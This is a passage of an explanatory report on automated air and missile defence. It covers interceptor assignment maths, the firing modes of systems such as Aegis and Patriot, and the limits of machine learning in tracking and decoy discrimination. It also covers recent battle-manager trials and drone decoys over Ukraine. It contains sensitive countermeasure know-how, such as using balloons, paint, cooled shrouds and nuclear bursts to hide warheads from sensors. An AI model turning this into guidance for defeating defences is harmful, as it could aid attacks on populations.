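subject to Σi xij ≤ Nj for every weapon type j

- i numbers the threats and j numbers the types of weapon.
- Vi is the damage if threat i gets through.
- pij is the probability that one weapon of type j destroys threat i.
- xij is the number of weapons of type j to fire at threat i, which must be a whole number, zero or more.
- Nj is the stock of type j.
- Σi means "add up over all threats", Σj would mean the same over weapons, and Πj means "multiply together over all weapon types".

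If each interceptor misses with probability 1 − p and the misses are independent, two interceptors both miss with probability (1 − p)². The product is therefore the chance that threat i survives every interceptor fired at it, and multiplying it by Vi gives the expected damage from that threat.

For a small case, take a ballistic missile heading for a command post (V = 10) and a drone heading for a warehouse (V = 4). The defender has two large interceptors and one small one. A large interceptor destroys the missile with probability 0.7 and the drone with probability 0.9. The small one has a 0.1 chance against the missile and a 0.6 chance against the drone. If the defender fires everything, there are six possibilities:

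| Two large interceptors | Small interceptor | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the missile | At the drone | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 |
| One at each | At the missile | 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1 |
| One at each | At the drone | 3.0 + 0.16 = 3.16 |
| Both at the missile | At the missile | 0.81 + 4.0 = 4.81 |
| Both at the drone | At the missile | 9.0 + 0.04 = 9.04 |
| Both at the drone | At the drone | 10.0 + 0.016 = 10.02 |

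The best choice is to fire both large interceptors at the missile and the small one at the drone. A simpler program that picked the best weapon for each threat in turn would send one large interceptor to each, because the large interceptor is the better weapon against either threat. Only the small one would then be left, and the expected damage would be at least 3.1.

The answer depends on numbers that people supply. If the warehouse were worth 6 instead of 4, the best plan would be to fire one large interceptor at each threat and the small one at the drone. The hit probabilities come from tests and simulations and may be wrong for a new weapon. Misses may also not be independent. If both large interceptors miss for the same reason, such as a bad track, the missile survives with probability 0.3 instead of 0.09, and the expected damage rises from 2.5 to 4.6.

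The formula also assumes that no second wave is coming, so it assigns no value to saving interceptors. A realistic program adds a penalty for each interceptor used or holds some in reserve. It may also have cheaper options. The Marine Corps' MADIS air-defence system can jam a drone, launch a Stinger missile at it or fire a 30 mm cannon, Defense One reports.

A person could work through six possibilities on paper. With 20 threats and 40 different interceptors, there are 21^40 combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 53 zeros, because the crew can fire each interceptor at any threat or hold it back. No computer can check them all, but search methods from operations research find good answers quickly without machine learning. People can't do this well under pressure, so the case for software is very strong, at least when the threats have been identified correctly.

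### Launch and the four firing modes

Before launch, the software calculates where the interceptor can meet the target and checks that the launcher is ready and has a safe direction to fire in. Many interceptors then receive corrections from the ground or ship during flight, so a bad track can still send them to the wrong place. Whether the launch needs a person depends on how the crew has set the system:

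| System | What people set beforehand | What can happen unaided | How a person stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun | Mode, target speed limits, directions closed to fire | Search, tracking, firing, checking the result, firing again | Hold-fire control, or taking the gun out of automatic |
| Aegis, a warship's combat system | Written conditions on tracks, and the response to each | Launch at any track that meets the conditions | Cancelling the engagement, or a switch that blocks firing |
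| Patriot, a land-based missile battery | Identification rules, places to defend, firing mode | Choice of launcher and launch at a ballistic missile | Blocking the engagement, or an order to hold fire |
| Iron Dome, a land-based rocket defence | Protected areas and firing mode | Tracking, impact prediction, choice of interceptor | Withholding or interrupting the launch |

Phalanx leaves the supervisor the least time. Its 20 mm bullets are effective to roughly 1.5 km, and a missile flying at 0.9 km/s covers that distance in under two seconds. In automatic mode the gun fires based on speed and course alone, without an IFF check. A sailor can hold fire, but against a fast missile the main decision is whether to switch on automatic mode beforehand.

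Aegis lets the captain be much more specific. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how officers write "doctrine statements", which set conditions such as a track's speed, altitude, direction and identity, and then choose among four settings. In the manual setting, people direct the engagement. Two intermediate settings automate progressively more of the preparation, but someone must still approve the shot, even in the one called Auto SM. Only the fourth, Auto-Special, launches at a matching track unless someone intervenes.

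Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, which armies use mainly against ballistic missiles. A standing order from higher command also limits what the battery may fire at. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. US forces have two orders to stop firing. Under "cease fire", they let interceptors already in the air continue, and under "hold fire", they also destroy those interceptors in flight where possible.

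Public accounts of Iron Dome differ on whether an operator must approve a launch. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) describes an operator who has to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. Other accounts class the system as a supervised weapon that can fire by itself. Both could be true if crews change the mode during heavy salvos, but Israel hasn't published its firing settings.

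### Where machine learning comes in

Armed forces don't publish this software, so outsiders have to piece together what it does from manuals, contracts and statements by makers. These suggest that older methods still do most of the work:

| Step | Usual method in service | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Thresholds and filters | Some drone sensors, to remove birds and clutter |
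| Tracking | Kalman-type estimates | Mostly research |
| Fusion | Statistical matching and weighting | Some newer systems and prototypes |
| Identification | IFF and hand-written rules | Recognising drones in camera images and radar signatures |
| Ranking | Time to impact, landing point, list of places to defend | Prototypes |
| Assignment | Optimisation and fixed rules | Prototypes that recommend shots |
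| Launch | Rules and safety checks | None publicly known |

Learned recognition is most useful where engineers can't write explicit rules. They can use equations to predict the path of a falling rocket, but they have none that describe how a small drone looks against a cluttered hillside. Training data is a problem for the later steps because real missile attacks are rare and differ from one another. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations, and the software may learn patterns specific to the simulated enemy.

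The US Army describes its use of AI in combat units as unsettled. "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet", begins Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an article on the Army's website. This is a fair description of newer, learned algorithms, but not of algorithms in general, since Patriot has run on them for decades.

### What recent trials measured

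The most relevant trials concern Guam, the US island in the western Pacific, where the Army is connecting several air and missile defences. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a prototype "battle manager" against a simulated attack at Fort Bliss, Texas. The company says the software combined data from the weapons due to go to Guam into one air picture, analysed it with AI and recommended what to fire.

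According to ExecutiveBiz, Lockheed also claims that the software examined hundreds of tracks, met every criterion for the demonstration and was working in the laboratory within 24 hours of arriving. Given Lozano's remarks about soldiers waiting for engineers, a one-day installation would be a real improvement. But installation time measures how quickly the software connects to other equipment. It doesn't measure how quickly or accurately the software recommends a shot.

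The product chooses shots using thousands of simulations, which could mean machine learning or a large table of answers worked out in advance. Lockheed says it will "recommend the optimal weapon for each incoming threat" (*Lockheed Martin demonstrates IAMD battle management prototype*, Australian Defence Magazine, 2026). The two-threat case shows that choosing the best weapon for each threat may not produce the best plan for all of them, so a useful test would compare the software's whole plan with the best possible one.

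Anduril, a younger defence company, demonstrated a rival battle manager during the military exercise Valiant Shield 2026. The software connected Army, Air Force, Navy and Missile Defense Agency systems less than six months after the company won the contract, according to Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026* (2026). The six-month figure also measures speed of development. To show that the software improves performance in combat, the Army would have to run the same attacks with and without it and publish the time to launch, the wrong identifications and the number of interceptors used.

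Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) came closer to that design in an older simulation study, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They divided the time an incoming threat allows among the steps of the kill chain, then simulated increasing pressure. People made the decisions in the low-stress case, AI assisted them in two moderate cases, and the high-stress case was fully automated. This is a sensible way to match automation to the time available. But they left for future work better data on how long people take to decide and simulations of several engagements at once, when a crew is most likely to need help.

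### AI in Golden Dome's command system

Golden Dome needs software that can link sensors and interceptors from every service across a continent. Slides from a closed Pentagon briefing in August 2025 listed an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), but officials gave no details of what it would mean in practice. One participant said AI is needed because Russia or China could launch hundreds of missiles, while North Korea or Iran might launch a dozen or so. Another said that when the services have to point sensors at a new threat, they still do much of the coordination by hand and under extreme time pressure.

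Automating that coordination could save a lot of time without involving AI in the decision to fire. If an officer has to telephone another command to get a radar turned, an automatic message can make the request almost instantly. Mark Piper, a general at the US-Canadian air-defence command NORAD, wants to go further, with an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Software can pass on a message that fast, but it can't form a reliable track in milliseconds if the radar needs several seconds of readings. The satellites in the American Physical Society's study needed at least 45 seconds to detect an ICBM and estimate its path.

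Progress so far has mostly been in connecting systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that General Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that a live demonstration by nine companies had shown the new network to be "comparable" to what the Missile Defense Agency and the Army already had. The plan is to have it operational by 2028. Matching the old systems is a reasonable first milestone for a network that has to replace them, but it doesn't yet show that AI has made the defence faster.

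Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the first two large tests also focused on software and on new links between sensors and weapons. Both tests involved live firing, according to AFCEA's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026). Gibson wants bigger and more complex tests over the next year, if Congress provides the money.

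The Pentagon has tried something similar before with JADC2, a project to connect sensors and weapons around the world. It has proved difficult and is still unfinished, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. Golden Dome's design is secret, which Guetlein has defended as protection against adversaries, but the secrecy also prevents outside engineers from checking which decisions the software will make. In September 2026, senior officers were still describing AI's role as a future one, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

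### Plans for smaller crews

The Army hopes automation will let it defend more places with fewer soldiers. In March 2025 Lozano told Defense News that a launcher typically has a crew of at least two or three. A Patriot battery can have up to eight launchers, according to The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, so a full battery would need at least 16 to 24 people just for its launchers. For Golden Dome, Lozano wants missiles kept in containers or in the ground, tested remotely and visited every couple of weeks. Remote control could achieve most of that reduction in crew without any AI.

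AI matters more in the control centres. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told a conference in 2025 that software recommending intercepts could cut the crew from a dozen people to "two men in a can" and move the human from in the loop to on the loop. This is a contractor's forecast, not a trial result. In the earlier example of 100 drones and a 350-second window, two operators checking every drone between them would have 7 seconds for each. To keep up, they would have to check each drone in half the time the example assumed or let the software engage some drones unchecked.

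Lozano's plan is to write down what each operator does at each terminal, work out which data leads to which decision, and then program software to make those decisions. The software would have to return a decision to a person whenever it lacked the authority to make it. People would then get the hardest cases, possibly very late. Suppose the software deals with 90 of the 100 drones and returns ten. Two operators would have 70 seconds per drone if the software returned them at the start, but only 10 seconds if it returned them with 50 seconds left.

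Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reports that Lozano expects fewer people to run the engagement centres and to spend less time doing it. The article adds that the difficulty will be bringing decision-makers up to speed on the battle after they have left the watching to AI. It also reports that language models couldn't yet reason about space or follow a situation in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. Lozano said that in the near term the Army would "wait for technology to completely catch up", and that a human could still be in the loop. Language models have improved a good deal since October 2025, so the technical objection may be out of date, but a better model wouldn't by itself solve the problem of a supervisor who hasn't been following the battle.

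For now the Army is adding air defenders. It plans to expand the Patriot force by a quarter. For both Patriot and THAAD, it is also merging the job of running the fire-control equipment with the job of running the launchers. It wants to recruit 300 more soldiers before the merged job begins, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026).

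## Telling real missiles and drones from decoys in flight

A smaller crew with better software still has to decide which objects on its screens to intercept. Engineers use the term "discrimination" for separating real weapons from decoys and debris. It is hardest in space, where an ICBM's warhead coasts among pieces of its own rocket and anything else the attacker released. Aftergood (2016), in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*, introduces a summary of a classified study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. He lists discrimination among the reasons a comprehensive defence against ICBMs remains difficult and perhaps impossible.

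### Why a balloon can pass for a warhead

Air slows a balloon far more than a warhead, but above about 100 km there is almost no air. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, so if a missile releases a half-kilogram balloon and a half-tonne warhead at the same velocity at that height, they follow the same path. The defender has to find some other difference between them. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, examined how an attacker could hide such differences.

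One way to tell a warhead from a decoy is by the strength of its radar echo, measured as a radar cross-section in square metres. For a metal-coated sphere much larger than the radar's wavelength, the cross-section is πr², so a balloon 2 m across has a cross-section of about 3 m² from every direction. A bare, cone-shaped warhead reflects very little from the nose and much more from the side. But if the attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon of the same size, the echo matches that of an empty balloon, because the coating reflects the radar waves before they reach the warhead. Making a warhead look like a decoy in this way is called anti-simulation, and it is often easier than building a decoy that looks like a warhead.

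A radar can also look for spin and wobble. A warhead usually spins to keep its nose forward, and its wobble depends on how its mass is distributed. The side turning towards the radar returns a slightly higher frequency, and the side turning away returns a slightly lower one. On a cone with a radius of 0.3 m spinning twice a second, the edge moves at 3.8 m/s, which shifts the frequency of a 3 cm radar wave by about 250 hertz. A smooth balloon around the warhead hides most of this motion, and the attacker can also spin the empty balloons. Sessler and colleagues also considered whether a radar could detect the warhead pushing against its balloon from within.

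Infrared sensors can estimate temperature. A sphere in sunlight warms until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs. Ignoring heat from the Earth, it settles at

T = (aS/4eσ)^(1/4)

where a is the fraction of sunlight the surface absorbs, e is how efficiently it radiates heat, S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre) and σ is a physical constant. If a and e are equal, the sphere settles at about 5 °C. If a is four times e, it reaches 120 °C, and if a is a quarter of e, it falls to −76 °C. The attacker can therefore choose a balloon's temperature by choosing its paint.

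An object's rate of temperature change is harder to disguise. A light balloon reaches a steady temperature within minutes, while a heavy warhead's temperature barely changes during the flight. The attacker can counter this by insulating the warhead from the balloon around it, putting small heaters in the empty balloons, or choosing a paint that keeps every balloon close to its starting temperature.

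Drag does eventually separate light objects from heavy ones. It slows an object at a rate of

ρv²CA/2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, C depends on shape, A is frontal area and m is mass. Identical balloons have the same C and A, so an empty half-kilogram balloon slows a thousand times faster than one with a half-tonne warhead inside. At 100 km, though, the air is less than a millionth as dense as at sea level. The American Physical Society estimates that the atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last 10 seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A defender who waited for that would need interceptors close to every city.

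Successes against shorter-range missiles are weak evidence that defences can stop ICBMs, because Patriot and Israel's Arrow-2 intercept inside the atmosphere, where balloon decoys are useless. Decoys used there have to be denser or carry electronics. Russia's short-range Iskander missile, for example, releases small darts that transmit radio signals and give off heat.

### The view from the interceptor

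An interceptor for use in space carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. Its infrared sensor can detect the warhead and any decoys only about a minute before impact. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that they remain points of light until the last second or two, because each image falls on only one or a few of the sensor's pixels. Until then, the sensor can measure only how bright each point is in several infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates.

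By the time the sensor can make out an object's shape, the kill vehicle has little time left to change course. Accelerating at four times gravity for one second moves it sideways by 20 m, and the objects may be hundreds of metres apart. Ten seconds of the same acceleration would move it about 2 km, if it had the fuel. The choice of target therefore has to come several seconds before the sensor can make out a shape, and deciding faster wouldn't make the shape visible any sooner.

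Attackers can also try to hide the warhead altogether. Sessler and colleagues describe a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin. Total heat radiation varies with the fourth power of temperature, so the shroud would give off about 1/230 as much as the same surface at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. A sensor would have to come 15 times closer to detect it, cutting a minute's warning to four seconds. The actual warning would be even shorter, because radiation falls more steeply with temperature in the infrared bands that kill vehicles use.

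Other methods need less engineering. A missile can break up its last stage into pieces that look like warheads on radar, and North Korea has shown that it can break up a stage. A missile can also release objects that all look different, so the defence has no typical decoy to rule out. The most drastic method is to set off a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere. The American Physical Society estimates that a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and that large tracking radars couldn't follow anything behind it.

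### What one good measurement is worth

Suppose a missile releases ten objects, one of which is the warhead, and the defender can't yet tell them apart. Each has a 10% chance of being the warhead. A sensor then takes a reading of one object that is ten times likelier to come from a warhead than from a decoy. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P = Lp/(Lp + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the object is a warhead before the reading, P is the probability after it, and L is how many times likelier the reading is from a warhead than from a decoy. With p = 0.1 and L = 10, P is 1/1.9, or about 53%. It is no higher because each of the nine decoys also had a chance of producing the reading by accident.

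| L | Probability that the object is the warhead |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 92% |

If the attacker has made the objects look identical to the sensor, L is 1 and the probability stays at 10% however long the crew deliberates. Firing two interceptors at every object would use 20. The United States has 44 interceptors built for this job, and the American Physical Society expects crews to fire four or five at each object they can't rule out, because single shots often miss. At that rate, stopping one missile hidden among ten objects would take 40 to 50 interceptors, which could be more than the entire stock.

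Extra time helps if the problem is sensor noise, because averaging 100 independent readings cuts the random error to a tenth, which can make a useless measurement useful. Waiting may also help if the objects change, such as when they pass into the Earth's shadow and start to cool. But waiting only helps if a sensor is observing the objects and there is a difference to detect. In midcourse the crew already has more time than it can use, so better measurements would help far more than a longer decision window.

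The defence can get more information by shooting an object and observing the result. If there are ten equally likely candidates, hitting an empty balloon raises the probability that each of the other nine is the warhead from 10% to 11%, provided the defence recognises that it hit a balloon. The United States has put 22 sensor packages on commercial satellites to observe the flash of an intercept. The American Physical Society thinks these sensors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, but is less sure they could distinguish a destroyed warhead from part of the rocket.

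### The argument over countermeasures

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the defence the United States was then planning. The study's 11 physicists and engineers worked from open literature and made one assumption in the defence's favour, that it would already have every sensor and interceptor planned for 2010 or later.

Critics replied that the study put no upper limit on the attacker's skill. A country that can build a rocket may still fail to make a balloon inflate properly around a warhead in space, and a failed decoy might make the warhead easier to find. In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, a member of the panel defends its method on the grounds that outsiders may not be able to observe a country's development work, so analysts have to judge what its engineers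 can do. The panel therefore assumed that a country's countermeasures would be about as advanced as its missiles.

That assumption is reasonable for planning a defence, but it isn't evidence that a particular country has the balloons. The American Physical Society's later work gives it some support, as it suggests that engineers could test a balloon enclosing a warhead well enough on the ground, out of sight, although lookalike decoys might need flight tests. US intelligence thinks North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but North Korea hasn't demonstrated them in a long-range missile test.

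The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the US system, has always described its task more narrowly. Kadish (2000), then head of its predecessor, said the aim was to stop a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures". If North Korea's decoys are crude, the agency's claims and the physicists' calculations could both be correct. The dispute is therefore partly about how sophisticated those decoys are and partly about how much a defence should be expected to handle.

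The agency cited test results in response to the first version of the American Physical Society's study, published in 2022. According to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022), agency spokesman Robert Carver said that two tests since 2017 had been operationally realistic, and that three interceptors had engaged two ICBM targets with countermeasures and destroyed both warheads. The agency and its supporters also argue that outside scientists rely on old data because the current data are secret. Lamb, the study's chair, said public information was enough to answer general questions of this kind.

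The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, takes a position between the two. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 financial year, DOT&E says the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures". It also warns that adversaries are developing threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency can build targets and computer models to represent them.

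### Which tests included decoys

The system built to stop ICBMs in midcourse has had 20 intercept tests, the twentieth in December 2023. Lewis and Grego (2021) list the first 19 in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, and Wright gives more detail on the decoys used up to 2018.

| Test | Result | What flew with the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Hit | One large balloon, possibly also the upper rocket stage |
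| January 2000 | Miss | The same set; the sensor's cooling failed |
| July 2000 | Miss | A balloon that didn't inflate properly; the kill vehicle didn't separate |
| July and December 2001 | Both hit | One large balloon and the upper stage |
| March and October 2002 | Both hit | One large balloon and two small ones |
| December 2002, December 2004, February 2005 | All failed | Irrelevant, as no kill vehicle reached the target |
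| September 2006 | Glancing blow | No decoys |
| September 2007 | Hit | No decoys |
| December 2008 | Hit | Balloons planned, but they didn't deploy |
| January 2010, December 2010, July 2013 | All missed | Decoys planned; equipment faults |
| June 2014 | Hit | Two balloons and the upper stage |
| May 2017 | Hit | The upper stage and probably one small balloon |
| March 2019 | Both interceptors hit | Undisclosed; the second interceptor hit an object other than the warhead, as intended |
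| December 2023 | Hit | Undisclosed countermeasures |

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes, leaving out the glancing blow. Nine of the 11 involved something meant to confuse the kill vehicle, if you include the agency's undisclosed countermeasures. None of the nine other tests failed because the kill vehicle chose the wrong object. Most failed because a sensor, guidance system or booster didn't work.

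The test record is weaker evidence of discrimination than it first appears, because the decoys whose appearance is public were easy to tell from the warhead. To the kill vehicle's sensor, the 1999 balloon was about six times as bright as the warhead, and the 2001 balloon was probably more than three times as bright. The small balloons of 2002 were a third to a half as bright. Engineers also gave the kill vehicle information beforehand about each object's appearance. When Kadish heard during the July 2000 test that the balloon hadn't deployed as planned, he said that this "presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect".

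In two fly-by tests in 1997 and 1998, the kill vehicle observed a group of objects without trying to hit any of them, and it couldn't distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead. According to Wright, later intercept tests didn't use those decoys. Early plans also called for a test against a tumbling warhead, which would be harder to hit because its brightness fluctuates, but by 2019 the agency still hadn't run one. In every successful test, the sun lit the target against a dark background.

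These choices made sense in the early tests, which were mainly about whether one object could hit another in space. It is harder to defend tests designed this way as evidence that the system would work in a war. Vice Admiral James Syring, who then ran the agency, said the 2017 target included decoys and matched the scenario he would expect in a real engagement, Defense Daily reported. Wright judged from video of that test that the decoy was much dimmer than the warhead and the rocket stage much brighter. Syring could still be right about North Korea's likely decoys, but the public can't check because the agency decided in May 2002 to classify the details of its targets, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016).

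The Missile Defense Agency also cites a much better overall record of 92 successes in 112 attempts. That total covers several systems, including Patriot, which doesn't face balloon decoys in space. The record is good evidence that interceptors can hit what they aim at, but much weaker evidence that an ICBM defence would aim at the right object.

Recent tests have relied more on radars. In a December 2023 test described in TWZ's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*, a large floating radar tracked the target, used new software to separate it from other objects, and sent the result to the command centre. The kill vehicle then used its onboard sensor to make its own selection. The target was an intermediate-range missile, which is slower than an ICBM.

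In June 2025, after years of delay, a radar in Alaska built for discrimination (telling real threats from decoys) tracked its first live ICBM-like target, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025). The interception was simulated. Lockheed, the radar's maker, says in a press release carried by AviationPros, *Lockheed Martin and Missile Defense Agency Demonstrate Critical Radar Capability* (2025), that the target carried countermeasures and the radar successfully discriminated it. The Missile Defense Agency, as quoted by Breaking Defense, said only that the radar had acquired, tracked and reported the target.

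### What machine learning could add

Learned recognition helps most when several weak clues agree. Suppose five readings of an object are each twice as likely from a warhead as from a decoy. Any one of them raises the probability of a warhead from 10% to only 18%. If the readings are independent, all five together are 32 times as likely from a warhead and raise the probability to 78%. A person watching a screen would struggle to combine small differences in brightness, wobble and radar echo across ten objects, but software can do it almost at once. The danger is that it counts the same clue twice, for example by treating brightness in two neighbouring infrared bands as independent when both depend on the object's temperature and paint.

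Academic researchers usually train networks for this job on simulated signals. They model cones, cylinders and spheres, calculate the radar echo or infrared brightness as each one spins and wobbles, and train the network to identify the shape. Some have also measured scale models with laboratory radars. Researchers often report accuracies above 90%, but usually on test signals from the same simulation or laboratory as the training signals. Such a score shows that the shapes can be distinguished in principle, but not how well the network would identify a real warhead with an unknown coating at the edge of a radar's range.

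A new type of decoy is a more serious problem. A standard classifier can only assign labels from its training, so it will label an unfamiliar balloon as either a warhead or one of the old decoys, sometimes with high confidence. Suppose the network labels 95% of warheads and 5% of familiar decoys as warheads. With one warhead among ten objects, the label "warhead" is right about 68% of the time. If the other nine objects are new decoys and the network labels half of them as warheads, the figure falls to 17%, and the crew may have no sign that anything has changed.

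Researchers have methods that let a network label an object "unknown" when it doesn't resemble the training data. This is useful in a factory, where a person can go and inspect the object. In missile defence, the object might still be a warhead, so the crew may have to fire four or five interceptors at it.

Better data would help, but real data are scarce. Twenty intercept tests in a quarter of a century supplied a few dozen objects at most, and engineers chose many of the balloons to look different from the warhead. A network trained on those tests could get a perfect score by learning that decoys are much brighter or much dimmer than warheads, and an attacker could defeat it by using paint to make their brightness similar. The US military also records other countries' missile tests, but a country can keep its best decoys for a war.

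An attacker who knows roughly how the defence works can respond faster than the defence can learn. Changing a coating or adding a heater might take weeks, and the defender may not observe the change until the attack. If the signals from the full balloon and the empty ones overlap completely, no algorithm can separate them, since L is 1 for every reading. Machine learning can make better use of sensor measurements, but only if they contain some difference between the balloons.

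The Pentagon is nevertheless looking for help from AI. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software to combine radar, video, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. "Existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to the request, quoted by Military Times. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, with a confidence score for each alert. The software should work with an analyst approving its output, with a person supervising, or automatically.

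"Closely spaced" objects can be kilometres apart. A radar using 3 cm waves and a 10 m antenna has a beam about 3 km wide at a distance of 1,000 km. It may be able to distinguish two objects whose distances from it differ by only centimetres, but if they are at the same distance and in the same beam, their echoes merge. Software can sometimes split a merged echo by following it over time or by using a second sensor that views the objects from the side. This is a promising use of AI because the information exists and the difficulty is in combining it.

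The time limits are less demanding than they look for most of an ICBM's flight, because five seconds is a tiny part of a 20-minute coast through space. Five seconds matters much more in the final minute, when the kill vehicle and the target can close at more than 7 km/s and would cover about 37 km in those five seconds. Military Times reports that companies should show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing tools, but gives no figure for accuracy. A useful trial would include decoys that the developers had never seen and measure how often the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

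### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Decoys that fly through air can't be as light and simple as balloons, because they need wings and an engine and have to match the speed and height of the weapon they imitate. This is fairly easy if the weapon is a slow propeller drone. Russia mixes unarmed drones with armed Shaheds in its raids on Ukraine. The best-known decoy, the Gerbera, is smaller than the Shahed and made largely of foam and plywood. Some decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered plastic that focuses radar waves and reflects them back to their source, so that a small drone returns the echo of a larger one.

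In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones then flying at Ukraine, citing people with knowledge of the drones. The share varies from raid to raid and may have changed considerably since. The Ukrainian air force's nightly tallies don't give a reliable figure, because they often group decoys with other types of drone, and a crew that destroys a drone at night may never learn which type it was.

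In the earlier example, 100 drones arrived together and a base needed at least five operators to check them all within 350 seconds. If half were decoys, half the operators' attention would go to drones that couldn't do much damage. The decoys would also occupy launchers and use up interceptors, and the price of those interceptors affects whether it is worth holding fire.

More time helps here because a drone gets easier to identify as it comes closer. A Shahed weighs about ten times as much as a Gerbera and has a larger, louder engine, so microphones and heat-sensitive cameras can pick up differences that a distant radar can't. An interceptor drone flying at 80 m/s towards a drone coming at 50 m/s would close a 10 km gap in 77 seconds and could send back pictures on the way. The defender has a much better chance of getting a measurement that separates these two drones than one that identifies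 the warhead in a balloon, provided that a person or a machine uses the extra seconds to take it.

Machine learning also has a better chance of telling drones from decoys than of picking out warheads in space. Ukraine can examine wreckage and record large numbers of real drones, so developers don't need to rely on simulated ones. Networks that recognise small drones from camera images, or from the flicker that propellers add to a radar echo, commonly score above 90% in published tests. They may perform much worse in fog, at long range or on a new airframe, and Russian designers can alter the next batch of drones, but engineers can keep retraining the networks on new examples collected after each raid.

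In a raid of 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, a system that correctly identifies about 90% of each type will still label about five armed drones as decoys. Even a drone correctly labelled as a decoy can be dangerous. Russia has put small explosive charges on some Gerbera decoys and cameras on others, which gives defenders a reason to keep engaging drones they have recognised as decoys. No camera outside the drone can reliably show whether there is a charge inside.

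### The ADM-160, a missile that imitates aircraft

The US military's ADM-160, or Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, is a small jet-powered missile without a warhead that an aircraft releases hundreds of kilometres from the target. Its electronics receive an enemy radar's pulse and send back a stronger one, so a decoy less than 3 m long can appear on a radar screen as a fighter or bomber. Planners program its route in advance to resemble that of a real attack. A later version can also jam radars.

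Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* that wreckage found in Iran is the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using the ADM-160 decoy there. They link its use to US and Israeli efforts to monitor Iran's damaged air defences. A decoy can help with this even if nobody fires at it, because when crews switch on their radars to track what looks like a bomber, distant aircraft and satellites can record where the radars are and how they operate.

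A decoy flying at 0.25 km/s and detected at 200 km would take more than 13 minutes to arrive, long enough for the crew on the ground to compare several sensors. A second radar on a different frequency might show a much smaller object if the decoy's electronics don't cover that band. Once the decoy was close enough, an infrared camera could show a small missile where the radar indicated an aircraft. But every extra minute of transmission makes the radar easier to locate and attack, and a real bomber could release its weapons long before it came within range of the camera.

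A crew could avoid much of this problem by identifying the object with passive sensors, such as cameras and receivers that pick up reflections of broadcast signals. These sensors don't transmit, so they don't reveal the crew's position. But they tend to have shorter range or lower accuracy than a large radar, so the crew might still need to switch the radar on before firing. If the crew has only the main radar, waiting would mostly give it more of the echoes that the decoy was built to produce.

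## When the decoy costs less than the interceptor

A crew that can't tell whether an object is a decoy or an attack drone can still fire at it. Whether the crew should fire depends on what the interceptor costs, how many are left, and how much damage the object would do if it were an attack drone.

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to mount it. If a $4 million missile brings down a $40,000 drone, the ratio is 100. Decoys raise the ratio because they can draw the same missile and cost less than the drones they imitate.

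### What each side pays

Interceptor prices are fairly well known because the Pentagon publishes them in its budget documents. The table below uses CSIS's figures for four American missiles, as listed in Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026). Prices can change quickly. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* reports that the price of one version of the SM-3 rose from about $9 million in the 2021 budget to nearly $24 million in a 2024 supplement, and attributes the rise to uncertainty about future orders.

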